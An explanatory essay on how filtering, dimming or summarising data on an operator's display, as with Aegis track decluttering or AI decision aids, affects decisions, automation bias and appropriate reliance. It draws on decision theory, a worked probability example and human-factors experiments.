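# How removing data from an operator's view affects decisions and reliance on automation

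## Operators, displays and the parts of a task that automation can take over

An operator is a person who supervises an automated system and can accept, correct or override what it does. Operators often cannot directly see what they supervise. A power-station controller watches gauges and alarm lists, an air-traffic controller watches symbols on a map, and a clerk who checks insurance claims with an AI tool reads whatever the tool puts on the page. Raw data means the measurements and records before any software selects, combines or interprets them. Operators depend on a display for what they know of the raw data, and few displays show all of it.

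The US Navy's Aegis air defence system follows aircraft and missiles by radar and guides the ship's own missiles against them. Each object that the radar follows appears on the operator's screen as a "track". Taylor (2025), in the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, describes naval screens filled with hundreds of contacts, any of which might be a seabird or part of a coordinated drone attack. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe an Aegis setting called Drop-Track doctrine, which removes a track from the display when it meets preset criteria for being false, such as bad weather on the radar. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested a screen that dims the symbols of real aircraft that an algorithm rates less threatening.

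Hiding every track that software rates false or harmless usually helps an operator, because she has fewer symbols to read and the ones that remain deserve her attention. But if a small, slow drone fits the software's criteria for a flock of birds, the display hides it too, and her screen looks the same as it would if the drone were not there.

Information removal means taking task data out of an operator's view, whether or not the operator can call it back. The questions are how this affects the operator's decisions and reliance on the software, compared with a display that keeps all the data visible, and whether the effects change when the software also picks the target and fires.

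### Four stages, and where autonomy falls among them

The usual terms come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work that automation can take over into four functions. Information acquisition is gathering data, which on the ship means the radar sweep and the choice of which returns reach the screen. Information analysis combines the data into an assessment, for example that a track is hostile. Decision and action selection is choosing how to respond. Action implementation is carrying out that choice, here by launching a missile.

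Each function can be set anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, largely independently of the others. In a hospital, software might produce the whole diagnosis while a doctor chooses the treatment unaided. Similarly, an Aegis crew can switch on separate functions, listed by Kahn and colleagues, that fall at different points of the model.

| Aegis function | What the system does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
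| IFF doctrine | Sends an "identification friend or foe" query to aircraft within a set area | Information acquisition |
| Drop-Track doctrine | Takes tracks off the display when they meet the criteria for false tracks | Information acquisition |
| Identification doctrine | Labels a track friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF reply | Information analysis |
| Auto SM doctrine | Picks out threatening targets and notifies the operator, who engages them by hand | Information analysis, close to decision selection |
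| Auto-Special doctrine | Fires at threats that meet set parameters, unless a person halts it | Decision selection and action implementation |

Automation has information-level autonomy when it is limited to acquisition and analysis, meaning that it gathers, selects or interprets data and leaves the decision to a person. It has action-level autonomy when it chooses an action, carries it out, or both. On Aegis, Drop-Track and the identification doctrine work at the information level, and Auto-Special works at the action level.

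In practice, the border between automating information and automating decisions is less clear. Denmark signed a contract in October 2026 for counter-drone software. A human still decides on any strike, according to Centrum.cz's *Skoro dvě stě hlášení o dronech za dva týdny*, a Czech news report. The software mostly operates at the information level, giving the operator an assessment of what an object is, how it behaves and what it resembles. But it also suggests a response. In the four-stage model, a recommendation is a low level of automated decision selection, because the software has done some of the choosing before the operator starts.

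Sometimes a single human approval separates partial from full autonomy. Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes a test in which software identified an incoming drone from several radars and cameras, a reconnaissance drone confirmed the identification by image recognition, and a human made the final decision to launch an interceptor. The first two steps would not have to change for the process to become fully autonomous, which the head of the company, Intelic, said was possible.

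Requiring human approval does not guarantee that a person is really deciding. The US Army's Patriot, a missile-defence system much like Aegis, was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of them Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. They cite the researcher John Hawley, who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

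### The ten-level scale

An older scale, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, rates how much of a decision the computer takes over, from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Auto-Special, which fires unless somebody stops it, is at about level 6.

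Critics have disputed whether a single scale of decision automation can describe such systems at all, but many of the steps up the scale reduce the information the operator receives. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts every time, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator learns about what it did. Lower on the scale, the step from showing all the options to showing a short list removes options from the operator's view.

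Researchers who compare whole systems often rank them by degree of automation, which depends on how many stages of a task are automated and how fully. More automation within one stage raises the degree, and so does extending automation to a later stage. The ranking does not measure how far apart two systems are, and it cannot order some pairs, including one that a designer worried about hidden data would want to compare. One display filters heavily and leaves every choice to the operator, while the other shows all the tracks and recommends which to engage. The filtering display is more automated at acquisition and the recommending display is more automated at decision selection, so neither has the higher degree overall.

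### Highlighting keeps the raw data in view and filtering does not

Highlighting and filtering are similar ways to automate information acquisition, but they have very different consequences. Highlighting marks some items as important and keeps the rest on the display, while filtering shows only the items that the automation selects. Both direct the operator's attention, and the same algorithm can drive either one.

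When a power plant trips (shuts down automatically), a large number of alarms go off, many of them a normal result of the trip. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, describes an aid that highlights the unusual alarms "without taking away any information from the operators". A filter using the same logic would show only the unusual alarms.

Highlighting and filtering may serve about equally well as long as the algorithm is right, and the filtered screen is easier to read. They differ when the algorithm is wrong. On the ship, a highlighting display that misjudges the drone still shows it as a plain, unmarked symbol. The operator may well overlook it, but she can also notice that this "flock of birds" has held a straight course for ten minutes. A filter would remove the drone from the screen, and then even a careful, skilled operator could not catch the error unless some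 other source told her about the drone.

Classifying a system as information-level does not settle how much power it has. Our operator makes every decision to engage or hold fire, and the software is officially there only to inform her. Yet the outcome for each hidden track is already fixed, because she cannot decide to engage something she does not know about. An irreversible filter therefore works like an automated decision to leave certain objects alone. How many objects it hides depends on a cutoff that someone chose in advance. The experiment accompanying *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* (Feher), a Navy report on software that automatically declutters low-threat tracks, compared a medium and a high cutoff for the algorithm.

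Nobody reads hundreds of tracks with equal care, so an operator with an unfiltered screen also misses things, and in no consistent pattern. A good filter could miss things less often than she does. Even then, the two arrangements would differ in what the operator can do once the algorithm has failed.

### Five forms of removal

Filtering is one of several ways to remove data from an operator's view. These methods differ mainly in what remains on the screen and what the operator must do to recover the rest.

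| Form | What happens to the data | On the air-defence display | Can the operator recover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | An item or a whole kind of measurement goes for good | The screen no longer gives altitude for any track | No |
| Filtering | Automation selects items case by case and leaves out the rest | Tracks that fit the criteria for birds do not appear | Only if the design provides a way |
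| Dimming | Items stay in place but become faint | Low-threat aircraft turn pale grey | Yes, by looking |
| On-demand access | Data stay off the screen until the operator asks for them | Altitude appears after a click on the track | Yes, with an action |
| Replacement by a summary | One conclusion stands in for the data behind it | The word "hostile" replaces speed, course and IFF reply | Only if the design keeps the data behind it |

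Decluttering means making a crowded display easier to read by deleting or dimming items judged less important. Only deletion removes the items permanently, so a finding about decluttering means little unless the reader knows which method the designers used.

Dimming is a borderline case of removal, because the data stay on the screen and only become less noticeable. On-demand access is harder to classify. The data remain available, but clicking to see them takes time, and the operator needs a reason to do it. If a filter hides data but allows recall, the operator may also not know there is anything to recall, because the space where the data would appear is empty. A summary puts an answer in that space, so she may not feel that anything is missing.

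Alarm systems in nuclear control rooms can either rank alarms by priority or suppress the less important ones. In *Advanced Alarm Systems*, published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2000, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed the evidence behind the guidance for such systems. They found support for processing alarms to reduce their number, and stressed that operators should have access to the suppressed ones.

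### Data about the task and data about the automation

An operator can lack data about the task or data about the automation. Altitude, speed and the IFF reply are task data because they describe the aircraft. A confidence score, an error rate or a list of the rules that fired is data about the automation because it describes how the software reached its output. Information removal, as defined above, concerns task data.

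In an account of research on separating radar clutter from threats, published by NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, a team member says that a radar operator in an air-defence situation also wants to know why the system made its decision. The Brookhaven researchers asked for both kinds of information: how reliable an alarm is, and what operators need to confirm whether it is valid.

If the screen shows only "hostile, 70 per cent", an operator knows that she should check the label but has nothing to check it against. If it also shows that the aircraft is climbing along a civil air route, she can test the label against that, even if she doesn't know how the software works. Cross-checking, which means comparing the automation's output with other data before accepting it, therefore requires task data. An explanation can supply some, for instance "hostile because it did not answer the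 IFF query", but it contains only the data its designers chose to include. An aircraft that the filter has removed normally comes with no explanation.

### Terms for what the operator does

Reliance means following the automation's output or letting it act. When our operator treats a track as friendly because it is labelled "friend", she relies on the identification software. When she does not search for hidden tracks, she relies on the filter, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. An operator with no time to check may rely on software she distrusts.

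Overreliance means following the automation when it is wrong and the available evidence could have shown the error. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley class it as misuse of automation and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. An operator over-relies, for example, if she fires on an aircraft that the automation has labeled "hostile" even though her own screen shows an airliner's course and climb.

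Suppose the filter hides the drone and the operator does nothing. She has relied on automation that was wrong, but by the definition this is not overreliance, because no evidence available to her could have shown the error. Removing data can therefore make an operator look better calibrated while the ship becomes less safe, because some of her avoidable errors have become unavoidable. A study that counts only overreliance would not detect this change.

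Kahn and colleagues describe two usual forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the operator fires at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when the operator misses a drone among birds. Filtering leads most directly to omission errors. Summaries can lead to either, because the operator may fire at an aircraft wrongly labelled hostile or fail to act against one wrongly labelled friendly.

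Situation awareness is knowing the system's present state, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Our operator has it when she knows that a track is climbing, that this fits an airliner leaving an airport, and that it will soon pass overhead. A crew can lack it even when the ship's systems have the correct data. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported it as military and descending.

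Workload is the mental effort a task requires. Having forty fewer symbols to scan usually lowers it, and needing ten extra clicks to find an altitude raises it. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does the task after the automation stops working. In our example, this is how well the operator can tell the birds from the drones herself when the filter fails and every track returns to the screen at once.

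## What theory predicts when an operator loses data

### An ideal decision maker can ignore extra data

In decision theory, more information never makes an ideal decision maker worse off, a result that comes from the mathematician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one source of information more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a person with the first source can achieve any set of expected losses, one for each possible state of the world, that she could achieve with the second.

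*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern form of the theorem. Source B is a "garbling" of source A if someone could produce B from A by discarding data or adding noise, without observing the world again. If B is a garbling of A, everyone who reasons correctly with probabilities does at least as well with A as with B, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever is at stake. Conversely, if A is at least as good as B for every such person and every decision, then B is a garbling of A.

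A display with items removed is a garbling of the full display, because anyone could produce it by covering part of the screen. An ideal air-defence operator can ignore the tracks she does not need, so she never does worse with all of them in view. Likewise, if software summarises a track's speed, course and IFF reply as the label "hostile", she does at least as well with those three items and the label as with the label alone.

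The theorem does not rank every pair of displays. If one display shows altitude but no IFF replies and another shows IFF replies but no altitude, an operator cannot derive either one's data from the other's, so which is better depends on the task.

### When removing data pays

The theorem assumes that reading data takes no time or effort and that the operator picks the best action for every combination of data. Neither is true of people. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) dropped the second assumption and studied people or programs that follow a fixed rule, such as a regulator who applies a set statistical test. They proved that more informative data can lead these decision makers to worse decisions. For rules that depend only on the current belief, they also found that extra data never hurts if and only if moving from a middling belief to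 more extreme ones never raises the expected loss on average. A rule that works badly at strong beliefs can break this condition.

Reading also takes time and causes mistakes. An operator with 300 symbols on her screen may spend a minute on a seagull, or read off the altitude of the neighbouring track. Removal can be worth it if it saves enough of this, and the trade-off fits in one line:

**S > p × L**

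Removing data helps an operator only if S > pL, where S is the search effort saved, p is the probability that the operator needed a removed item, and L is the loss from not having it. Suppose a filter that hides likely birds from an operator watching for drones saves effort worth 1 unit per watch, and missing a drone is a loss of 10,000 units. The filter helps only if it hides a drone the operator needed to see on fewer than one watch in 10,000.

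An operator "needed" an item only if she would have noticed it and acted better because of it. If she would have overlooked the drone among the 300 symbols, filtering it out did not make her decision worse. S should include the mistakes that clutter causes elsewhere on the screen, since avoiding them can be a large part of the benefit. On-demand access can reduce L to the effort of a click, if she thinks to request the item.

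Of the three, p is probably the hardest to estimate, because it changes with circumstances. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise industrial plants, that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide the development of abnormal ones. A designer who estimates p from months of routine patrols will get a low number, which may be far too low on the day someone flies drones in a way that resembles birds.

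### A worked example with two readings

A small example shows how much can depend on a single item. Suppose that a track is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and that the software's label is right 90% of the time. The operator also has two readings of her own, each of which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The errors of the label and of the two readings are independent, and all wrong decisions are equally bad. Over 1,000 tracks, this is what she can expect to see:

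| What the readings show | Label right | Label wrong | Chance that the label is wrong | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the label | 576 | 4 | 0.7% | Accept |
| One agrees and one contradicts | 288 | 32 | 10% | Accept |
| Both contradict the label | 36 | 64 | 64% | Override |

The last row matters most. The probability that the label is wrong and both readings contradict it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, and the probability that it is right and both contradict it is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. When both readings contradict the label, it is therefore wrong with probability 0.064 / 0.100 = 0.64, so she should override it. In 1,000 cases, doing so corrects 64 of the software's 100 mistakes and introduces 36 new ones, which makes 92.8% of her decisions correct.

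With one of the readings deleted, the remaining reading contradicts 80 of the wrong labels and 180 of the right ones, so a contradicted label is wrong with probability only 80/260, or 4/13. If the operator overrode every contradicted label, her accuracy would fall to 80%. Her best policy is to accept every label, which makes 90% of her decisions correct but catches no errors.

The reason is that when two readings agree, they are right 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time, while the software is right 90% of the time. A single reading is right only 80% of the time.

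Testing the operator without the software would not reveal any of this. She is right 80% of the time with either one reading or two, because she can only guess when the two conflict. A designer could easily conclude that the second reading is useless. A designer who tested each reading separately alongside the software would find that neither improves on the label, and might delete both.

Economists call items complements when they are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI advice. Its value depends on what it adds to what the person already knows, which can be more or less than the advice is worth alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured this added value and found that every AI model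 contained at least 20% of the total available information value that human decisions had left unused. The human decisions also contained information that the models lacked.

In the example, deleting a reading lowers accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points, a drop that could easily go undetected in a small experiment. It also ends effective oversight, because the operator still has the authority to override the software but is never in a situation where she should.

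The average also understates the loss if the software can get worse. Suppose jamming cuts the label's accuracy to 50% and nobody notices. An operator who overrides the label whenever both readings contradict it still gets 80% of her decisions right, while one who accepts every label gets only 50% right.

The second reading is not always worth keeping. By the formula above, its value per track is 0.028 times the loss from a wrong decision. If a wrong decision is as bad as losing an hour of the operator's time, the reading is worth about 100 seconds per track, and a designer should remove it if the operator needs longer than that to find and use it.

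The example also depends on misses and false alarms being equally bad. Suppose the label is "friendly" and the one remaining reading suggests "hostile". If missing a hostile aircraft is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, she should treat the track as hostile, even though the label is probably right. One reading can then still support some oversight, but with many false alarms.

### Reliance can rise for good reasons

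*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when their own judgement differs from the AI's. It defines the appropriate level of reliance as that of a rational decision maker with the same information. This benchmark can be used to study how removing data from an operator's view should affect reliance.

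In the example, the operator's own judgement differs from the label on 260 of 1,000 tracks with either display, assuming she tosses a coin when her two readings conflict. She should follow the label on 160 of these (62%) when she has two readings, and on all 260 when she has one. Removing a reading therefore raises the appropriate level of reliance from 62% to 100%, although neither the software nor her unaided accuracy has changed. An operator who always agrees with the software relies on it too much when she has two readings, but appropriately when she has one.

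*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) states the general principle that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information a person has when deciding. If operators accept more labels after a designer simplifies their screen, they may have realized that they can no longer tell when the software is wrong. The increase alone therefore does not show that they have become lazy or complacent. Experiments on cross-checking can test whether people adjust in this way.

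Guo and colleagues' framework also measures how much the best combination of human and AI judgement improves on the better of the two alone. Here the improvement is 2.8 points with two readings and zero with one.

### When the reading and the label share a sensor

So far the errors have been independent. This is often unrealistic, because the reading on the screen may come from the same radar that feeds the software. Keep the display with one reading, still right 80% of the time overall, and let q be the probability that the reading is right when the label is wrong. After a contradiction, the label is wrong with probability

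**q / (1 + 2q)**

With independent errors, q is 0.8, which gives the earlier probability of 4/13. If q is 0.5, the probability falls to 1/4. If every labelling error comes from a radar fault that also spoils the reading, q is zero, and the reading contradicts only correct labels.

Agreement then becomes misleading as well. An operator who believes the label and her reading are independent will think a label confirmed by her reading has a 2.7% chance of being wrong. In the extreme case the true figure is 11.1%, which is higher than the 10% she started with.

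The two-reading display can also lose its benefit if one reading shares a sensor with the label. Suppose that reading fails whenever the label does. The two readings can then never both contradict a wrong label, so the operator's best policy is again to accept every label. She catches none of the errors, even though the screen shows as many readings as the display that let her catch 64% of them.

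People often overlook this kind of overlap. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of her own information when both draw on the same evidence, like a doctor who does not realise the AI has already counted a key test result. In their model, the AI helps her when overlap is low. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because she counts the same evidence twice. When overlap is high, giving her the AI's advice is never the best arrangement. This does not contradict Blackwell's theorem, which only covers people who combine their information correctly.

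Before removing readings from an operator's view, a designer needs to know which ones the software already uses. A reading that repeats the software's input is a good candidate for removal, but an independent reading can be worth keeping even if it is less accurate.

### Trust and self-confidence

Operators do not usually calculate probabilities when deciding whether to rely on automation. In a psychological account proposed in the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray argued that reliance depends on an operator's trust in the automation relative to her confidence in her own ability. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, takes its title from this idea. An operator who trusts the software moderately will use it if she thinks she is bad at the task and leave it off if she thinks she is good at it. Lee and See, in their review *Trust in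 automation*, add that reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload and the effort of switching the automation on.

On this account, removing data can increase reliance on automation without changing trust in it. If losing the altitude reading makes it harder to identify aircraft, the operator's self-confidence falls and the software looks better by comparison.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested a closely related idea. In the last of three experiments, 86 people looked for one hostile ship that was hunting or shadowing their own, and could switch on an aid that highlighted a suspect. When the number of ships on the screen rose from 2 to 15, average self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43 and use of the aid rose from 45% to 78%. Trust hardly changed. The gap between trust and self-confidence predicted who used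 the aid, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

However, Patton made the task harder by adding ships rather than removing data, so the psychological account makes no single prediction about removal. Deleting a measurement that operators need should lower their self-confidence and increase their reliance on automation. Removing clutter should have the opposite effect because it makes the task feel easier.

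It can also differ from the calculation. In the two-readings example, the operator's unaided accuracy stays at 80%, so her self-confidence would not fall if it matched her accuracy, but she should still start accepting every label. In Patton's data, self-confidence followed accuracy only loosely (a correlation of 0.34), so real operators may over-rely or under-rely on automation after a display change, depending on how the change affects their confidence in their own skill.

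### A picture of the process takes time to build

The arguments so far treat each decision separately, while Bainbridge's also considers what happens over time. She observed that experienced plant operators keep in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions, such as "this tank is filling faster than usual and will need attention in ten minutes", rather than raw data. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

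Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has no such picture, so she has to act on minimal information until she has had time to check and think. Restoring the data at that moment does not solve the problem, because she lacks the history. If the filter on the ship fails and 200 hidden tracks reappear, the operator can see where they all are, but she does not know which one has been circling for an hour. A summary such as "all tracks normal" may be accurate all morning and still leave her unprepared to take over.

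Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge describes control systems that correct for a drifting variable so well that no trend appears until the drift is beyond control. A display that shows only the controlled variable will look normal until then. Showing the size of the correction as well would reveal the problem earlier.

Keeping data on the screen does not guarantee that operators build a mental picture from them. Bainbridge cites research showing that people cannot watch for more than about half an hour a source on which little happens, and notes that operators can copy numbers into a log without noticing what they are. Her argument also applies only to failures slow enough for operators to use their mental picture. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she recommends a reliable automatic response.

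Her paper is based on experience of process plants and a few early studies, and it does not measure how much an operator's performance drops when data are missing. She advises keeping at least one source permanently in view for each type of information that operators cannot easily work out from another. She also advises that operators should not have to switch screens to collect the data for a single decision.

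### The automation controls what the operator cannot see

Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, treat the choice of what to display as a mathematical problem. They describe a system by its states, which are quantities that change over time. The operator sees some measurements and can work out others from them. The automation controls everything she can neither see nor work out, so the choice of display in effect determines what is delegated to it. This makes precise the earlier point that a filter can work like an automated decision.

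Their simplest example is a robot that moves along a line with a camera on top. It has four states: position, velocity, acceleration and the direction of the camera. An operator who sees the position can work out the velocity and acceleration by watching how it changes, which leaves only the camera to the automation. If she sees only the velocity, she can work out the acceleration, but she leaves both the position and the camera to the automation. If she sees only the acceleration, she cannot work out the velocity, because she does not know the starting velocity. Removing one number from a display can therefore take several quantities out of her control, or none if she can work out that number from what she still sees.

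The method then looks for the smallest set of measurements that meets two conditions. The operator must be able to work out everything her task requires, and she must be able to follow a minimum number of states, which is higher the less she trusts the automation. Vinod and colleagues applied this to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators. In normal operation, an operator with high trust gets measurements from 17 generators, one with moderate trust gets 22, and one with no trust gets all 54.

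The assumption that users who trust the software need less data is doubtful. In the two-readings example, if the software were right more than 16/17 of the time (about 94%), even two readings that contradicted it would not justify overriding it, so the operator could do without them. High reliability can therefore justify showing less data, but high trust can do so only when it matches the software's reliability. An operator who believes that the software is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, would receive less data under this scheme and miss the 64% of errors that the two readings would have let her catch. Vinod and colleagues acknowledge that overtrust is a problem, but they design for low trust and leave overtrust to possible extensions.

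Patton's review of earlier studies found that people who trust automation more tend to monitor it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. So trusting users probably look at less data, but this does not show that they need less. It may be a reason for concern, since the scheme would take data away from the people who already check the least. They would then have fewer chances to see the software make a mistake, so their trust could stay too high.

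The first condition offers some protection, because even a fully trusting operator keeps everything her task requires. But the model assumes that measurements are exact, so a second measurement of something the operator can already work out adds nothing. In one version of the grid problem, with every other generator out of service, an operator with no trust at all gets only 28 of the 54 measurements. The other 26 are redundant as long as every sensor works, but she would use redundant measurements to notice when a sensor fails.

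## Experiments on how much task information people receive

Researchers can test how data affect the decision itself by leaving out the automated adviser and giving people the same task with more or less data. People may find the task harder, take longer or make more errors, and removing data can improve one of these measures while worsening another. For example, an operator with fewer symbols on her screen may feel sure of herself and decide within seconds, but be wrong more often. Many experiments measure only one or two of the three.

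### A target-hunting game with one, five or nine reports

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and several universities built a computer game in which a player sends four military units around a 14-by-14 grid to capture targets. The game adds a new target every 15 seconds, and targets do not move. The player never sees them on the map and has only text reports that each name a square, such as D2. Each report has a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong one is off by one square horizontally or vertically.

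In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory each played three rounds of 18 targets. They got one, five or nine reports per target, depending on the round. All the reports on a target arrived within 16 seconds, and old reports stayed on the screen. The researchers measured the time from the first report to the capture.

Extra reports make the best guess much more accurate in this game. If one report puts the target at C7 and another puts it at C9, it must be at C8. With a single report, the best guess is right half the time. The rules imply that, away from the edges of the map, it is right about 98% of the time after five reports and about 99.9% after nine, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the first five.

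The researchers also wrote an "ideal observer", a program that received the same reports at the same moments and combined them perfectly. It sent out a unit when the first report arrived and redirected it if later reports ruled out the square it had been sent to. The program captured targets much faster with five reports than with one, but going from five to nine helped less.

The number of reports had no clear effect on the human players' speed. They averaged 19.1 seconds per target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

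The ideal observer shows that the extra reports contained useful information, but not that a person could have used it, because the program reads instantly. In the nine-report round, a new report arrived about every two seconds while the player was also steering four units and waiting for the next target. Memory was probably not the main problem, since the old reports stayed in view, but the player still had to compare the coordinates, work out which squares remained possible and perhaps turn round a unit already on its way.

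The researchers concluded that the players may have reached the limit of how much information they could combine. Some players may also have sensibly acted on the first report and ignored the rest because reading them would have taken too long. Capture times cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Either way, a designer could have deleted eight of every nine reports without measurably slowing these players. The experiment doesn't show that the extra reports did harm, because the one-report round was not reliably faster. The game also had no rare target that would be very harmful to miss and that only the ninth report would have revealed. In terms of the earlier formula, it tests whether the benefit of reading more reports makes up for the time it takes in routine cases, and provides little evidence about a filter that might hide one drone in 10,000 watches.

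### Two players who could see each other's data

In the second experiment, 28 pairs of student volunteers split the job. An intelligence officer read the reports and marked likely targets on a shared map, and an operations officer moved the units. In some pairs each player saw only the text data for their own role, while in the others both players saw everything.

Seeing everything did not significantly affect capture times, but the players rated their own situation awareness lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 against 3.76).

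The researchers suggest that players used the extra data to second-guess each other. The game logs partly fit this explanation. In some pairs that shared everything, the operations officer sometimes moved units well before the partner had marked a target and sometimes long after. Captures were slower in the rounds where this timing varied most. An operations officer who also does the partner's job may catch a few targets sooner and then fall behind on the rest.

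The awareness scores are self-ratings, so they may reflect lower confidence rather than a worse grasp of the situation. The trust scores concern a human colleague, and people may react differently to seeing the data behind software.

The same experiment varied what the players knew about their sources. Two of the four reports on each target came from a source that was right 90% of the time, and two from a source that was right 10% of the time. Captures took an average of 11.2 seconds when the screen labelled the sources correctly, 13.2 seconds with no labels and 17.0 seconds when the labels were swapped. Only the swapped labels made a statistically significant difference. If a designer doubts a reliability figure, leaving it out may therefore do less harm than showing it.

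### Faster decisions and more failed missions

Capture time reflects both speed and quality, because a player who sends a unit to the wrong square also loses time. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) measured speed and quality separately in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*. Participants guided a team of soldiers through a city, choosing one of three routes at each of ten stops. The software described the routes but didn't recommend one, unlike the adviser in later convoy experiments.

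One group saw a map with the routes coloured green, yellow or red for low, medium or high cost. Another group also saw the exact costs, as text and as a bar graph. The third group saw all of this and a forecast of the resources they would use over the whole mission if they kept choosing similar routes. Each of the two experiments had 60 participants, 20 per group.

In the first experiment, participants had to finish with at least 5 units of the soldiers' energy left, and all of them did. The colours-only group spent 85 seconds on its ten decisions, while the other two groups each spent 103 seconds, but this difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the team included a robot, and participants also had to finish with at least 10 units of its battery and 10 units of its fuel left.

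| What participants saw (second experiment) | Total time for ten decisions | Soldiers' energy used | Robot fuel used | Failed missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured routes | 92 s | 81.9 | 88.7 | 12 of 20 |
| Colours and exact costs | 158 s | 82.4 | 85.5 | 5 of 20 |
| Colours, exact costs and forecast | 183 s | 82.5 | 87.6 | 3 of 20 |

The group with the least information was by far the fastest but failed most often, probably because one colour cannot show which of several resources a route uses up. Someone short of fuel needs a route that saves fuel, and can't tell from a yellow line whether it marks one. The colour replaced the underlying data with a summary, which worked well enough when there were few resources to manage, but not when there were more.

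The groups' average fuel use differed by only about three units, but the colours-only group averaged 88.7 against a limit of 90, so this small difference put many of its members over the limit. All three groups used about 82 units of the soldiers' energy, against a limit of 95. Wright and colleagues suspect that participants prioritised the soldiers over the robot, although nobody had told them to.

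With practice, the two better-informed groups became steadily faster from the fourth stop onwards, and by the tenth they were nearly as fast as the colours-only group. A short trial of a new display can therefore exaggerate how much the extra data will slow operators in regular use.

The forecast seems to have added little. The gap between five failures and three is weak evidence of an effect, and most participants did not find the forecast useful. Participants who had it no longer agreed on which part of the display to rely on. Wright and colleagues did not measure workload, so their results don't show whether the slower decisions also felt harder.

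### Extra items that mislead and extra items that help

Information overload can occur even when people see only a few items and have no moving units to steer. Chewning and Harrell (1990) asked people to predict whether firms were heading for financial distress from four, six or eight cues. About a third of the participants showed signs of overload. They did not use all the cues, and their decisions became less consistent.

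A single item can also do harm if people give it too much weight. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score. Half the participants also saw the team names, which take no time to read. In four experiments, the names made basketball fans more confident but made predictions less accurate, partly because participants tended to bet on familiar teams against the statistical odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

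By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal forecaster would have done at least as well with the names as without them. The participants did worse with the names because they paid less attention to the statistics. If a designer had asked these fans which items to keep on the display, they would have said to keep the names.

Other studies suggest that confidence is a poor guide to how much data people need. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more relevant information. *Additional information* (Collins) describes a prediction task in which accuracy stayed at 17% while confidence rose from 24% to over 30% once people had all 40 variables.

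People may not notice missing data either. In an experiment by Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher, described in beSpacific's *People think they already know everything they need to make decisions*, people tended to believe they had enough data to decide, regardless of what data they had. If operators are similar, an operator who loses a useful reading may not feel her task has become harder.

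By contrast, the paired players in the capture game rated their awareness lower when they had more data. This may be because they could see reports piling up that they had no time to use, whereas a fan can study a list of statistics for as long as she likes.

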